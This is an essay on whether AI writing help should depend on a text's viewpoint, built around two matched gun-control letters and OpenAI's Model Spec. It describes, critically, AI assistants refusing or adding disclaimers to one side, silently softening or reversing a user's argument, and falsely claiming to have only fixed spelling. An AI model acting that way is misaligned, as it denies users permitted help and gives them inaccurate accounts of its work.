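# Should AI Help with a User's Own Writing Depend on Its Viewpoint?

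## The requests at issue and three meanings of "viewpoint-neutral"

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT to correct, translate or shorten an existing email, essay or letter. These requests are transformation tasks, in which the user supplies the text and the assistant changes its form. Most such texts are uncontroversial, but some are polemical, meaning that they argue hard for one side of a contested question and make no claim to balance. The question is whether the assistant should help any differently if the model leans the other way in its own answers, or if the provider (the company that trains the model and sets its rules) dislikes what the text says.

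Take two letters to a newspaper. One demands stricter gun control:

> It is a discrace that our goverment still lets any hothead walk out of a shop with a rifle. My cousin's town tightened its rules last year and there has not been a shooting since, which proves that gun laws work. Anyone who votes against them should be ashamed to look a greiving widow in the eye.

The other opposes it:

> It is a discrace that our goverment still wants to leave every decent family in town without a rifle. My cousin's town loosened its rules last year and there has not been a burglary since, which proves that gun laws fail. Anyone who votes for them should be ashamed to look a greiving widow in the eye.

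The letters are a matched pair, differing only in the side they take. They are equally long and equally heated, and they contain the same three spelling mistakes. They also share a bad argument, since one town's luck over one year proves nothing about gun laws in general.

### From spelling to argument

The smallest request either writer could make is a spelling check, which changes three words and leaves the assistant almost nothing to decide. Smoothing the style leaves it more to decide. "Hothead" is colloquial, and an editor might replace it with "unsuitable person", which is smoother but much milder. A translator into French has to choose between *tête brûlée*, closer to a daredevil, and *forcené*, closer to a madman. A summary requires a choice of verb, because "the writer shows that gun laws work" gives the claim more credit than "the writer claims that gun laws work". Cutting the letter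 by half probably means dropping either the cousin's town or the grieving widow, so the assistant decides whether the newspaper's readers get an argument or a reproach.

Heavier requests call for something the letter does not contain. To make the letter more forceful, the assistant has to add more heated language. To repair the weak argument, it has to find better evidence or else soften the claim from "proves" to "suggests", which improves the logic but makes the letter somewhat less forceful.

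The coding scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates modifying text from producing it. A request counts as modification when the user provides raw material and tells the system to change it, as in proofreading, paraphrase, reformatting and translation. Repairing an argument is a borderline case because the model supplies the new evidence. In practice, users often move between the two kinds of request. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people access to a model while they wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some wanted ideas, some wanted a review or expansion of their draft, and some wanted the whole essay. Twelve would not let the model generate any of the essay.

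### How common such requests are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort a sample of conversations by topic, and writing was among the top three. Citing the study, National Review reported that about two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify the user's text instead of creating something new. That share may be a little high, since editing or critiquing supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, together just over half of the 28.1% that involved writing. The rest of the two-thirds presumably comes from a category that combines summaries with newly written arguments.

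Writing's share of consumer ChatGPT requests has since fallen to 21.4% in September 2026, from 34.1% in July 2024, according to OpenAI figures reported in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). If two-thirds of writing requests still concern the user's own text, they make up about one in seven consumer requests. More than 1 billion people use the service, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

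These data leave out company accounts, where editing seems even more common. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts that users sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter asked it to edit text. Refining existing content accounted for 31% of prompts among journalists and other content creators, and 35% in marketing and advertising. The sample covers only the chat window, so it excludes editing done directly inside a document.

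None of these studies separates a letter about guns from an email about a meeting, so they don't measure how much of the traffic is polemical. Even a small share would be many letters, though, and some edited text reaches the public. Chavda (2026) reported in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that one in ten of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing.

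### How help can be unequal

Suppose both letter-writers ask the assistant to correct their letter and make it somewhat smoother. The plainest unequal treatment is refusal, where the assistant corrects one letter and declines the other. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar response called avoidance, where the reply is related to the request but does not fulfil it. In this case, the assistant would give one writer an overview of the gun debate instead of a corrected letter.

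The assistant may also do the job but add a disclaimer, an unrequested comment on the content. A note that one town's record proves little would be true of both letters, so adding it to only one would treat the writers unequally. The assistant may also put less effort into one letter, for example by making three corrections to each but improving the rhythm of only one. This is harder to notice because neither writer sees the other's letter.

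Some unequal help comes back as clean copy with the assistant's changes unmarked. The assistant may soften the wording, turning "a disgrace" into "a concern" and "should be ashamed" into "may wish to reconsider". Or it may change the conclusion, turning "which proves that gun laws fail" into "though the evidence on gun laws is mixed". Abdulhai and colleagues print a real example, in which a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to fix only the grammar returned "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. A writer who trusts the assistant with spelling could easily send that off without noticing.

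A single letter cannot reveal unequal treatment. If an assistant declines the anti-control letter, the cause might be the insult to voters, the subject of guns, or chance. If the same assistant accepts the pro-control letter, that rules out the insult and the subject, but not chance. A model can give different replies to the same request, and Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a given instance. A tester therefore has to submit both letters many times. The two letters also never match perfectly. A shooting is worse than a burglary, and a reader might think this alone gives one anecdote more weight. Using many pairs on many subjects reduces that problem but does not remove it.

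### Three senses of neutrality

Everyone in this dispute can claim to want neutrality, partly because the word has no settled meaning for AI. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have tuned their models against various tests of neutrality, yet *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes the definition as still unclear. The paper proposes tying neutrality to approval of an answer among people who disagree with one another. That standard may suit questions put to an assistant, but it fits editing badly, because a well-edited letter against gun control should displease supporters of gun control about as much as the draft did.

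Three other meanings fit better. Equal access means that when two texts differ only in viewpoint, the assistant accepts both or declines both, and gives them the same effort and commentary. Faithfulness means the output keeps the original's position, force and tone except where the user asked for a change. Equal effect means the help does not change the balance of opinion in public debate.

An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another. It might accept both letters without comment but turn each into two calm sentences about a complex issue. Access is then equal, but neither letter still makes its writer's argument. It might instead polish the pro-control letter, keeping every insult, and decline the anti-control letter. Its edits are then faithful, but access is unequal. It might also accept both and nudge each slightly towards stricter control, strengthening the first and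 weakening the second. A consistent shift towards one side, whichever side the writers were on, is directional bias, and a tester who only counts refusals will miss it. Whether an assistant helps and whether its help preserves the writer's position are separate questions, so a good record on one is not evidence of a good record on the other.

Equal effect differs from the other two meanings because perfectly even-handed help can violate it. Suppose a newspaper prints only letters with no mistakes, and gets ten of those a month from each side of the gun control debate. Then thirty supporters of gun control and ten opponents, none of whom could have written an error-free letter alone, start using an assistant that treats them all alike and changes nobody's position. The paper now has forty printable letters for gun control and twenty against. To restore the balance, the assistant would have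 to turn away twenty supporters because of their opinion, which equal access forbids.

Declining every letter about guns would not produce equal effect either, because it would favour people who spell well or can pay an editor. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that taking no action implicitly favours the stronger side. They add that neutrality of consequences is hard to evaluate because outcomes are uncertain, and that nobody can fully discern the intent behind a decision. Both problems make it hard to call an assistant neutral in some ultimate sense, but they matter much less for equal access and faithfulness, which a tester can check by comparing the two letters with the two outputs. Equal effect looks unworkable as a rule for individual requests, although a provider with a billion users might still have reason to worry about its total influence on debate.

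### Viewpoint and content

A provider may also have rules that apply regardless of which side a user takes. American free-speech law distinguishes rules about content from rules about viewpoint. *Viewpoint Discrimination*, an entry in MTSU's online encyclopedia of the First Amendment, gives the example of the Iraq War, where a ban on all speech about the war would be a rule about content and a ban on criticism of it would be a rule about viewpoint. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court repeated its older description of viewpoint discrimination as an "egregious form" of content regulation. Content rules that take no side often survive in court, according to *Content Under Pressure* (2022). This law restrains governments, not AI companies, so only the distinction carries over.

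"No help with letters about guns" is a content rule, and so is "no help with threats", which restricts a kind of statement rather than a topic. "No help with letters against gun control" is a viewpoint rule. Because a rule's wording can be misleading, applying it to both letters is a better test than reading it. "No help with texts that oppose public-safety measures" looks like a rule about a topic, but it would probably block the anti-control letter and allow the pro-control letter. A ban on "inflammatory" writing doesn't mention a viewpoint, but someone has to decide what counts as inflammatory. MTSU observes that viewpoint discrimination happens more often through official discretion than through the text of a regulation, and the same could be true of a model applying a vague instruction.

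There are four competing positions on what an assistant owes a writer whose view the provider, or the model in its own answers, would not endorse. The complicity argument is that anyone who knowingly improves a text shares responsibility for the wrong it does, so an assistant may, or even should, decline to help with views it has good reason to think wrong. The autonomy argument is that people have a claim to form and state their own opinions, and help that depends on agreement interferes with that claim. The neutral-tool argument is that the assistant is like a typewriter or a spelling checker, and the user alone is responsible for the text. The argument from professional role is that the assistant should follow the norms of printers, translators, editors and barristers, who regularly serve people they disagree with.

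## Whose words they are after a model has edited them

If an assistant that edits a letter is in some sense arguing the letter's case, the complicity argument is easier to make and the neutral-tool argument is harder. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) thought the ordinary notion of a speaker was too crude for questions like this because it combines three roles. The animator utters the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who "is committed to what the words say".

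In everyday conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but they can be split among several people. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives the example of a press secretary who speaks for a head of state. The press secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal.

The person who signs the letter against gun control is its principal, the one committed to what it says, even if they privately have doubts. Readers who object that one town's luck proves nothing are disagreeing with the signer, whether the assistant fixed three spellings or rewrote every sentence. An unrequested change to the conclusion matters so much because it makes the user the principal of a position they never took.

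The author's role is harder to assign. Goffman defines the author as the person who chooses both the sentiments and the words, but editing often divides those choices between the user and the model. A spelling check leaves both with the user, who meant to write "disgrace". A model that smooths the style chooses some of the words and, through them, a little of the sentiment, because "unsuitable person" lacks the contempt in "hothead".

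A translator chooses every word and, if the translation is good, almost none of the sentiment. Goffman counts simultaneous translation as speaking for someone else "in someone else's words", which is odd if taken literally, since a person being translated into French may not know a word of it. When an assistant cuts the letter by half, every remaining word is the writer's, but the assistant has chosen whether to keep the cousin's town or the grieving widow.

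When the assistant makes the letter more forceful, it has a share in both choices, though the user has set the direction. Its share is largest when it repairs the argument. If it replaces the example of the cousin's town with a comparison of burglary rates across twenty counties, the letter rests on a reason the user didn't have before. The assistant is then at least a co-author in Goffman's sense, though the user is still the only principal.

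### Asserting and writing for someone else

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are claims that Claude presents as true in its own voice. Arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request does not count as lying. Anthropic treats honesty as central to Claude's character, and without this distinction Claude could not honestly strengthen both gun letters.

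One way to test the distinction is to ask what an assertion commits a person to. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) write that a speaker is usually expected to defend a claim against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Suppose the assistant gives the opponent of gun control a new closing line, "A town that disarms its families has chosen the burglar's side." Producing that line doesn't commit the assistant to it. If a reader challenges the line, the letter-writer has to defend it, and if burglaries in the cousin's town go back up, any retraction has to come from the letter-writer too. The assistant can also sharpen the opposite letter a minute later without contradicting itself, just as a speechwriter can work for two parties.

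Some philosophers doubt that a model can commit itself to anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must be open to sanction by the people it deals with, and that current language models are not. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker, and there is little reason to think that a model has interests that such a loss could damage. Williams and Bayne themselves are less categorical, and compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, which is partway to a full assertion. The case of the closing line doesn't depend on who is right, since a human ghostwriter would not be committed to it either.

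Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI to make assertions by proxy, but this idea has met objections as a general account of chatbots. Williams and Bayne point out that when someone asks a chatbot a question, there is usually no clear principal behind the answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes the related objection that treating chatbots as proxies fails to show who is responsible for their output. Transformation tasks largely avoid both problems because a known person wrote the draft and will put their name to the result.

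Proxies differ in how much freedom they have, though. Someone who reads out a script only relays the principal's words, but a spokesperson who chooses the wording is, on Butlin and Viebahn's analysis, making claims of their own about what the principal believes. An assistant that corrects spelling is close to the script reader. One that rewrites a letter is more like the spokesperson, and it implicitly claims that its draft says what the user meant. That claim is false if the assistant has changed "gun laws fail" to "the evidence is mixed". The user can at least read the draft before sending it, whereas a head of state can't review a spokesperson's answers before they are given at a live press conference.

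This points to a limit on the exception for persuasive writing. An edited letter has two audiences, and honesty can differ between them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) gives the example of a climber who tells two friends to meet at 16.15 when he means 16.30. One friend knows that the early time is a trick to make the other, who is always late, arrive on time. The same sentence is honest towards the first friend and dishonest towards the second. Newspaper readers take the letter as the user's words, but the assistant speaks for itself when it describes its edits to the user. "I only corrected the spelling" is then a sincere assertion, and it is false if the assistant also removed "hothead".

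The twenty-county comparison raises the same problem. It is the user's claim in the printed letter, but when the assistant first offers it, the user will naturally take it as information, and a made-up figure would deceive the user before it reached anyone else. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues propose, as a rule for honest speech, that a speaker should not state something if there is reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake for them, would find the speaker's evidence too weak to rely on. A writer about to publish a statistic under their own name has a fair amount at stake, so the assistant should give the source or admit that the figure needs checking.

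Honesty does not require the assistant to volunteer its opinion of gun control. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues observe that a therapist who keeps personal beliefs out of a session isn't being dishonest, because disclosing them would not serve the purpose of the conversation. The same seems true of an assistant asked to fix a letter. Adding a disclaimer needs some justification other than the duty not to mislead.

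### Why summaries are different

A summary for a third party does not fit the exception, because a sentence like "The writer argues that gun laws fail" is the assistant's own report about a text. Goffman calls this embedding, where one speaker includes what another said in their own statement. The speaker making the report vouches only for the fact that the other person said it.

A translation and a summary can therefore go wrong in different ways. A French version of the letter that keeps its bad inference is a good translation. The summary "The writer argues that gun laws make no difference to crime" is false because the writer argues that they make crime worse. It would still be false if research showed that gun laws make no difference. The assistant's opinion of the letter doesn't affect whether a summary of it is true, so disagreement is a poor reason to decline to write one. A supporter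 of gun control who wants to answer the letter needs an accurate summary as much as anyone else.

A summary is the assistant's own statement, so saying that the letter "shows" its conclusion would endorse that conclusion. Some summaries leave out the reporting verb altogether. Goffman notes that if someone asks what a person said, we can answer "Shut the window", and the listener will understand that the order is not ours. Readers likewise attribute a bullet point that reads "Gun laws fail" to the letter when it appears beneath the letter. Once somebody pastes it into a briefing, that attribution is lost and readers take it as a finding.

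Some summaries, however, are shorter versions of the user's own writing rather than reports on it. If the letter-writer wants a two-sentence version to post online, the assistant is again writing on the user's behalf, so it can write "gun laws fail" without adding "the writer argues".

### Whether the model has a view to compare

A rule that made help depend on agreement would require knowing exactly what the model endorses, which is unclear even for one short letter. A model might oppose gun control but reject the claim that one town proves the point, or support gun control but agree that the cousin's town is safer than it was. Someone would have to decide which of these counts as disagreeing with the letter.

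Models' stated views also depend on wording. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, questionnaires that match voters with parties, and rewrote each in six ways. Two of the rewrites reversed the meaning, for instance by adding "not". The other four were meant to preserve it, for instance by switching between active and passive, or by turning "organisers should be able to request a certificate" into "what organisers should be able to request is a certificate". Four fairly small open-weight models then rated their agreement with each version from 1 to 7. The researchers sampled thirty ratings per version to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

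The rewrites that kept the meaning typically shifted the smaller of two Google Gemma models' ratings by 0.63 to 1.23 points, depending on the type of rewrite, and the larger model's by 0.53 to 0.92. Answers to the same prompt varied randomly by only about 0.24 to 0.42 points. Changing the policy had the largest effect, shifting the smaller model's rating by 2.10 to 2.31 points and the larger one's by 1.61 to 1.75. Changing the grammar had between about a quarter and a little over half that effect.

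The larger models were steadier, but they had a clear leaning less often. The larger Gemma model had one in only just over half of cases. The leading assistants are much bigger than these four models and may waver less, and few people ask for a political opinion as a single digit. The result is still awkward for an agreement rule, because editors reword text. An assistant could in principle decline a letter as the user typed it but accept the same letter after correcting it.

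A model's stated views can also change with what it has just read. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose positions on 51 political questions, including gun control, before and after they read political and historical works. After in-depth reading, the models' stated positions changed in 6.7% to 27.2% of cases, depending on the model, and overall they moved towards the politics of the text. These were 2025 models, and the readings ran to as much as 80,000 words, so a letter to a newspaper would probably have little effect. But a book manuscript can be that long, and under an agreement rule its author might get more willing help with the last chapter than with the first.

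A provider can reply that none of this matters because it can set the model's position itself. A newspaper has an editorial line even though its staff disagree and change their minds, and a company could write down that it supports stricter gun control. "What the model endorses" would then mean what the policy states. Goffman's account of the principal allows this, since people often take a position on behalf of an organisation, whatever they think privately. The model would only have to recognise which side a letter is on, which is usually much easier than consulting its own opinion.

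Basing the rule on the provider's written policy answers the complaint that the rule is indefinite, but it also changes the rule. The user's letter would have to agree with the company, and the company would need to explain why its opinion about guns should decide who gets help with spelling. A written policy also can't cover every question, so the model would have to improvise on the rest. If the provider's policy is to take no side on gun control, it endorses neither letter, so a model that helped only with what the provider endorses would turn both writers away.

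### Who answers for what

Because the user is the principal, they answer to readers for the whole letter, including the parts the assistant wrote. The editor of the journal *Ethics* has proposed a similar standard for scholars, according to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. Under it, authors must answer for their assertions, arguments and sources, not just for having used AI. That is easy after a spelling check and much harder after a repair, when the letter may rest on a county comparison that the writer has never read. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives a reason to hold the writer to the standard anyway: other people have to take what we send them as our assertions, so we have to make sure that we are in fact asserting it.

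The assistant is responsible for how well it does the work, and this responsibility grows as it composes more of the text. When it checks spelling, it is responsible for leaving everything else unchanged. A translated letter has to keep the original's meaning and intensity, and a shortened version has to keep what the argument depends on. Any evidence the assistant adds has to exist and support the claim, and a summary has to be true of the text. The *Ethics* editor thinks AI tools cannot take responsibility for what they produce. If that is right, these duties fall on the provider.

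None of them requires the assistant or its provider to agree with the letter. They also don't rule out blaming either one for helping with it. A speechwriter isn't committed to the claims in a speech, but can still deserve blame for helping to write it if the speech does harm.

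## What AI companies' published rules say about users' own text

AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing them. In the October version of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) included a transformation exception, which tells its models to comply with "limited requests" to translate, correct or summarise text that users paste in, even if the result contains material that the models would refuse to write themselves.

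OpenAI has revised the document since then, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the rules around five values. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He was judging the document as a whole, so individual clauses may have changed, and the details below describe the rules of October 2025. The Model Spec also describes intended behaviour, and according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, OpenAI still concedes that the models in its products do not fully follow it.

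### Ordinary polemics

The exception matters only for text that the model would refuse to write, and neither gun letter is in that category. For other text, OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command." Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of developers (the companies and individuals who build products on its models), those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. The model must do what a user asks unless a higher-ranked rule or instruction forbids it. None forbids a heated letter about guns, so the model should correct both letters.

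OpenAI justifies this by appealing to intellectual freedom. It doesn't want models to avoid topics in a way that, repeated at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". Equal effect is based on the same worry about the overall balance of debate, but OpenAI draws a more practical conclusion from it. The model should stop turning people away, but doesn't have to count how many supporters and opponents of gun control it has helped.

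The model also may not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". A separate fairness rule requires it to apply the same standards to similar cases. For example, it must give a proof of Pythagoras' theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. That rule is mainly about demographic traits, but its consistency requirement fits a matched pair of letters just as well.

One of OpenAI's examples comes very close to testing a rule that a model should help only with views it agrees with. A user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. OpenAI marks it as wrong for the model to refuse because height limits could stop cities growing sustainably and make people rely more on cars, which amounts to refusing because it disagrees. OpenAI also marks it as wrong to refuse to write a critique of OpenAI for not open-sourcing all its models, so protecting the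 provider's interests doesn't justify refusing either. Both users want new text, which the model shapes much more than text it only proofreads. If disagreement doesn't justify refusing to write new text, it is hard to see how it could justify refusing to correct a user's spelling.

OpenAI's rules became more permissive about persuasion than its first draft suggested. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied that draft in May 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's defaults. By October 2025, the model was supposed to give arguments for taxes if a user said taxes were bad and asked it to change their mind.

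OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company is reluctant to let its models judge causes. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This rules out an editorial line that a provider could otherwise write down and enforce. OpenAI still had to make moral judgements about which harms justify a refusal. But a list of harms is much shorter than a list of correct opinions, and people who disagree about gun control can often agree on most of the harms.

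Equal access also means adding commentary equally across viewpoints, and OpenAI's examples are less consistent about this. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a list of ethical questions first. But the approved argument for why Stalin was a good leader opens with a reminder that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. An approved paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people ends by adding that the critique is "not a condemnation of any religion or group", which the user did not ask for. Both additions are defensible when the model is writing from scratch, but in a user's own text they would present the user as making a concession they never made.

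Developers have a lot of freedom to make the model partisan. They may tell it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, or limit it to a single subject such as recipes. A pressure group could presumably build an editing tool that only helps its own side, although OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has changed the model's default neutrality. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form their own opinions.

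### How the transformation exception works

The exception lets the model produce disallowed content if the user has supplied it. OpenAI needs this exception because it treats disallowed content the same way even when it is written backwards, in code or in another language. Without the exception, the model could not translate a hateful comment for a moderator who has to decide whether to delete it. The exception has to be a root rule, and is one, because most of the bans it relaxes are root rules too.

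OpenAI gives translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar as examples, so similar tasks may also qualify. The output may contain only material drawn from the user's own text. The model must not add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for a harmful act. If a user pastes in a recipe for an illegal drug with one quantity wrong, the model may correct the spelling but not the quantity.

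The user also has to supply the text itself, not just a title or link. Otherwise, people could get a whole copyrighted book by asking for a "translation" of it. The exception covers only information, so the model shouldn't carry out a forbidden action just because the user calls it a translation.

In one OpenAI example, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get some. In another, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, although it would have to refuse if the user asked it to find a private person's phone number.

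The exception exists mainly because users gain little new capacity for harm when the model transforms a text they already have. OpenAI adds that many simpler tools can already encode, format, spell-check and translate. It also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation.

The main reason works well for private data, because putting a list of phone numbers into a spreadsheet reveals nothing the user couldn't already see. It works less well for translation, since someone who can't read Russian may learn a great deal from an English version of a Russian manual. It is weakest for persuasive writing, where the harm depends on other people reading the text. Someone who wrote a hateful leaflet already has the text, but a fluent German translation can reach people the original couldn't, and correct spelling may make readers take it more seriously.

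The point about other tools fills some of this gap. If free translation software would produce much the same German leaflet, the model prevents very little by refusing. But this applies only to fairly mechanical tasks, since an ordinary spelling checker can't repair an argument or find a better closing line.

None of these reasons is about whether anyone agrees with the text. The exception depends on how much harm the model would add. Besides relying on the model to prevent that harm, OpenAI may block particular requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse.

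### Which texts it covers

OpenAI divides disallowed content into three tiers: prohibited, restricted and sensitive. The only prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, even when transforming a user's text. The model may produce restricted content only when transforming the user's text, and sensitive content either then or in suitable contexts such as education, medicine or history. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the same treatment of prohibited and restricted content in the February 2025 version of the spec.

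The tiers' names don't make clear what they contain. Political persuasion targeted at a particular person or demographic group is in the restricted tier, along with dangerous information, private data and copyrighted works. The sensitive tier contains hatred of protected groups and support for violent extremism, as well as erotica and gore. The exception is therefore broader than its two mild examples suggest.

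One of OpenAI's own examples of forbidden targeting is a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The model must not write this letter, but if a user has already written it and wants the grammar corrected, the exception as worded applies and the model should comply. The same is true of a leaflet that demeans a religious group.

Another pair of examples shows how the rule on hatred differs from a rule about opinions. When a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes parents, the model writes it as requested. When another user wants to exclude white people, the model writes the advertisement but leaves the exclusion out. Both exclusions would put some readers off, but only race is on OpenAI's list of protected traits. The rule protects every racial group equally and would apply whatever the model or the company thought of the user's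 politics.

If the second user had pasted in a finished advertisement and asked for a spelling check, the rule on hatred would not have stopped the model from correcting the spelling and leaving the exclusion in. OpenAI's separate rule against facilitating illicit behaviour might have, because the exception lifts only the bans on restricted and sensitive content, and an advertisement that breaks housing law could count as illicit behaviour.

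Extremist propaganda raises the same problem. OpenAI tells the model not to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS, even with a disclaimer. Because extremist content is in the sensitive tier, the exception seems to let the model proofread a pamphlet the user has written. But recruiting for a terrorist group is a crime in many countries, and the rule on illicit behaviour bars the model from improving a user's plans. The most plausible reading is that the model should refuse to help a recruiter with the pamphlet but should translate it for a researcher who needs it.

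OpenAI could have settled this with an example, but neither the question about weed nor the alumni directory involves hateful or political writing. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

### Making a text more forceful

OpenAI's general permission for persuasion covers the gun letters. The model may write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, so it may also sharpen the ending of a user's letter. It may add evidence too, such as a comparison of burglary rates across counties, as long as the figures are real. OpenAI tells the model to get factual claims right unless a reasonable user would not expect them to be true, as in fiction, and a letter-writer would expect the figures to be true.

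OpenAI's rules are much less clear about how far the model may strengthen a text that it can work on only under the exception. The listed operations closest to strengthening are improving grammar and paraphrasing. Adding an argument to a hateful leaflet would plainly add disallowed content. A request to keep the same claims in the same order but improve the rhythm and use stronger verbs is harder to classify, because the output would contain new words, as every paraphrase does, but no new claim.

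OpenAI's ban on "refining dangerous details" gives little guidance on propaganda. OpenAI seems to have had instructions in mind, where the dangerous detail is a quantity or a temperature, but in propaganda the phrasing itself can make the text dangerous.

The reasons for the exception favour a strict reading, under which the model may correct a hateful leaflet but not make it more persuasive. Making a clumsy leaflet effective would give the user something they don't already have and couldn't get from basic spelling or translation tools. This limit is easy to apply to spelling but hard to apply to style, because removing a clumsy repetition partly corrects the text and partly makes it more persuasive.

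### Refusal as a way of not endorsing

OpenAI gives a different reason for declining in its rule on illicit behaviour. In its example, two users ask for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and one of them says they are building it and want to buy enough explosives. The model should refuse that user and answer the other, because helping someone who has shown illicit intent "would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior".

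The reasoning behind the transformation exception would allow the model to help the first user. The formula for the volume of a sphere is in any geometry textbook, so the user gains almost nothing from the model's help. OpenAI has the model refuse anyway because of what helping would express.

This reason would be hard to apply generally. If calculating a volume endorses a bombing, then correcting a letter against gun control presumably endorses the letter, and the model could honestly help only one of the two writers. OpenAI avoids this result by applying the principle only to illicit behaviour, but it doesn't explain why help should count as endorsement only there.

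OpenAI also uses the idea of endorsement to argue against refusing. In a guideline on controversial topics, it warns that declining to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". If helping and refusing can both be endorsements, the model can't choose between them on that basis alone.

The model endorses nothing in either case, in the stricter sense of presenting a claim as its own. A simpler reason to refuse the bomb-maker is that he has announced a plan that could kill people, and the model should not take part in it. A letter to a newspaper involves no such plan. OpenAI also tells the model not to question users about their intentions to decide whether to help, so an angry letter-writer shouldn't have to explain what the letter is for.

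### Leaving the rest of the text alone

The rules so far are about whether to help. A later passage, under the heading "Avoid overstepping", comes close to requiring the model to be faithful to the user's text. When a user asks the model to transform a text, OpenAI tells it not to change "any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask it to change. In a conversation, the model may point out other changes that seem warranted. If its output goes straight into another program, the model should follow the instruction without comment.

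In the example, a user wants type labels added to computer code that finds the smallest number in a list. The code wrongly starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a conversation, the model should add the labels, leave the bug unfixed and tell the user about it. When a developer has asked for only the modified code, OpenAI counts fixing the bug as a violation.

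If the writers of the two gun letters ask for a spelling check, the model should correct the three misspelled words in each and leave "hothead" and "proves" alone. It may also point out the weak inference from one town, as long as it does so for both letters. Like the note about the bug, that comment would help the writers see a weakness that an opponent could exploit. A note that gun control is a sensitive subject would not be useful to either writer.

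Code is an easier case than prose, though, because anyone can check whether a function finds the smallest number, but nobody can prove that "disgrace" is too strong a word. A model that tends to write in a milder tone could soften the word as if it were correcting an error. The rule also depends on how precise the request is. If a user asks a model to "fix the spelling," almost any other change breaks the rule, but "make this better" gives little indication of which changes the user wants.

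Other rules cover some of what this one misses. The model should be open about anything it does that might surprise a reasonable user, so it should not remove an insult and return the letter as if it had only corrected the spelling. It must also never steer the user towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented this commitment as part of helping people make their own decisions. But the commitment concerns influence on the user, and a model that softens a letter without saying so mostly influences the newspaper's readers. The rule against unrequested changes protects the writer more directly.

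That rule has only user-level authority in OpenAI's ranking, so users and developers can explicitly override it. This is sensible when a user asks for a gentler letter, but less comfortable when the instruction comes from a developer, such as an employer whose writing assistant tones down every complaint. OpenAI says the model must not quietly follow such an instruction in a way that would mislead the user. It makes an exception for instructions the developer has explicitly marked as confidential, although those are the ones a user would most need to know about.

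### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's approach

The first of the five values in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is faithfulness to human intent, which is broader than faithfulness to a text because what people have written is not always what they want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

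For the gun letters, this would allow a question about whether the line about the grieving widow might put readers off, but the model could not remove the line. The distinction is a good one, though the question could still lead to unequal treatment. A model might more readily predict regret for letters it is biased against, and only a comparison of both letters would show this.

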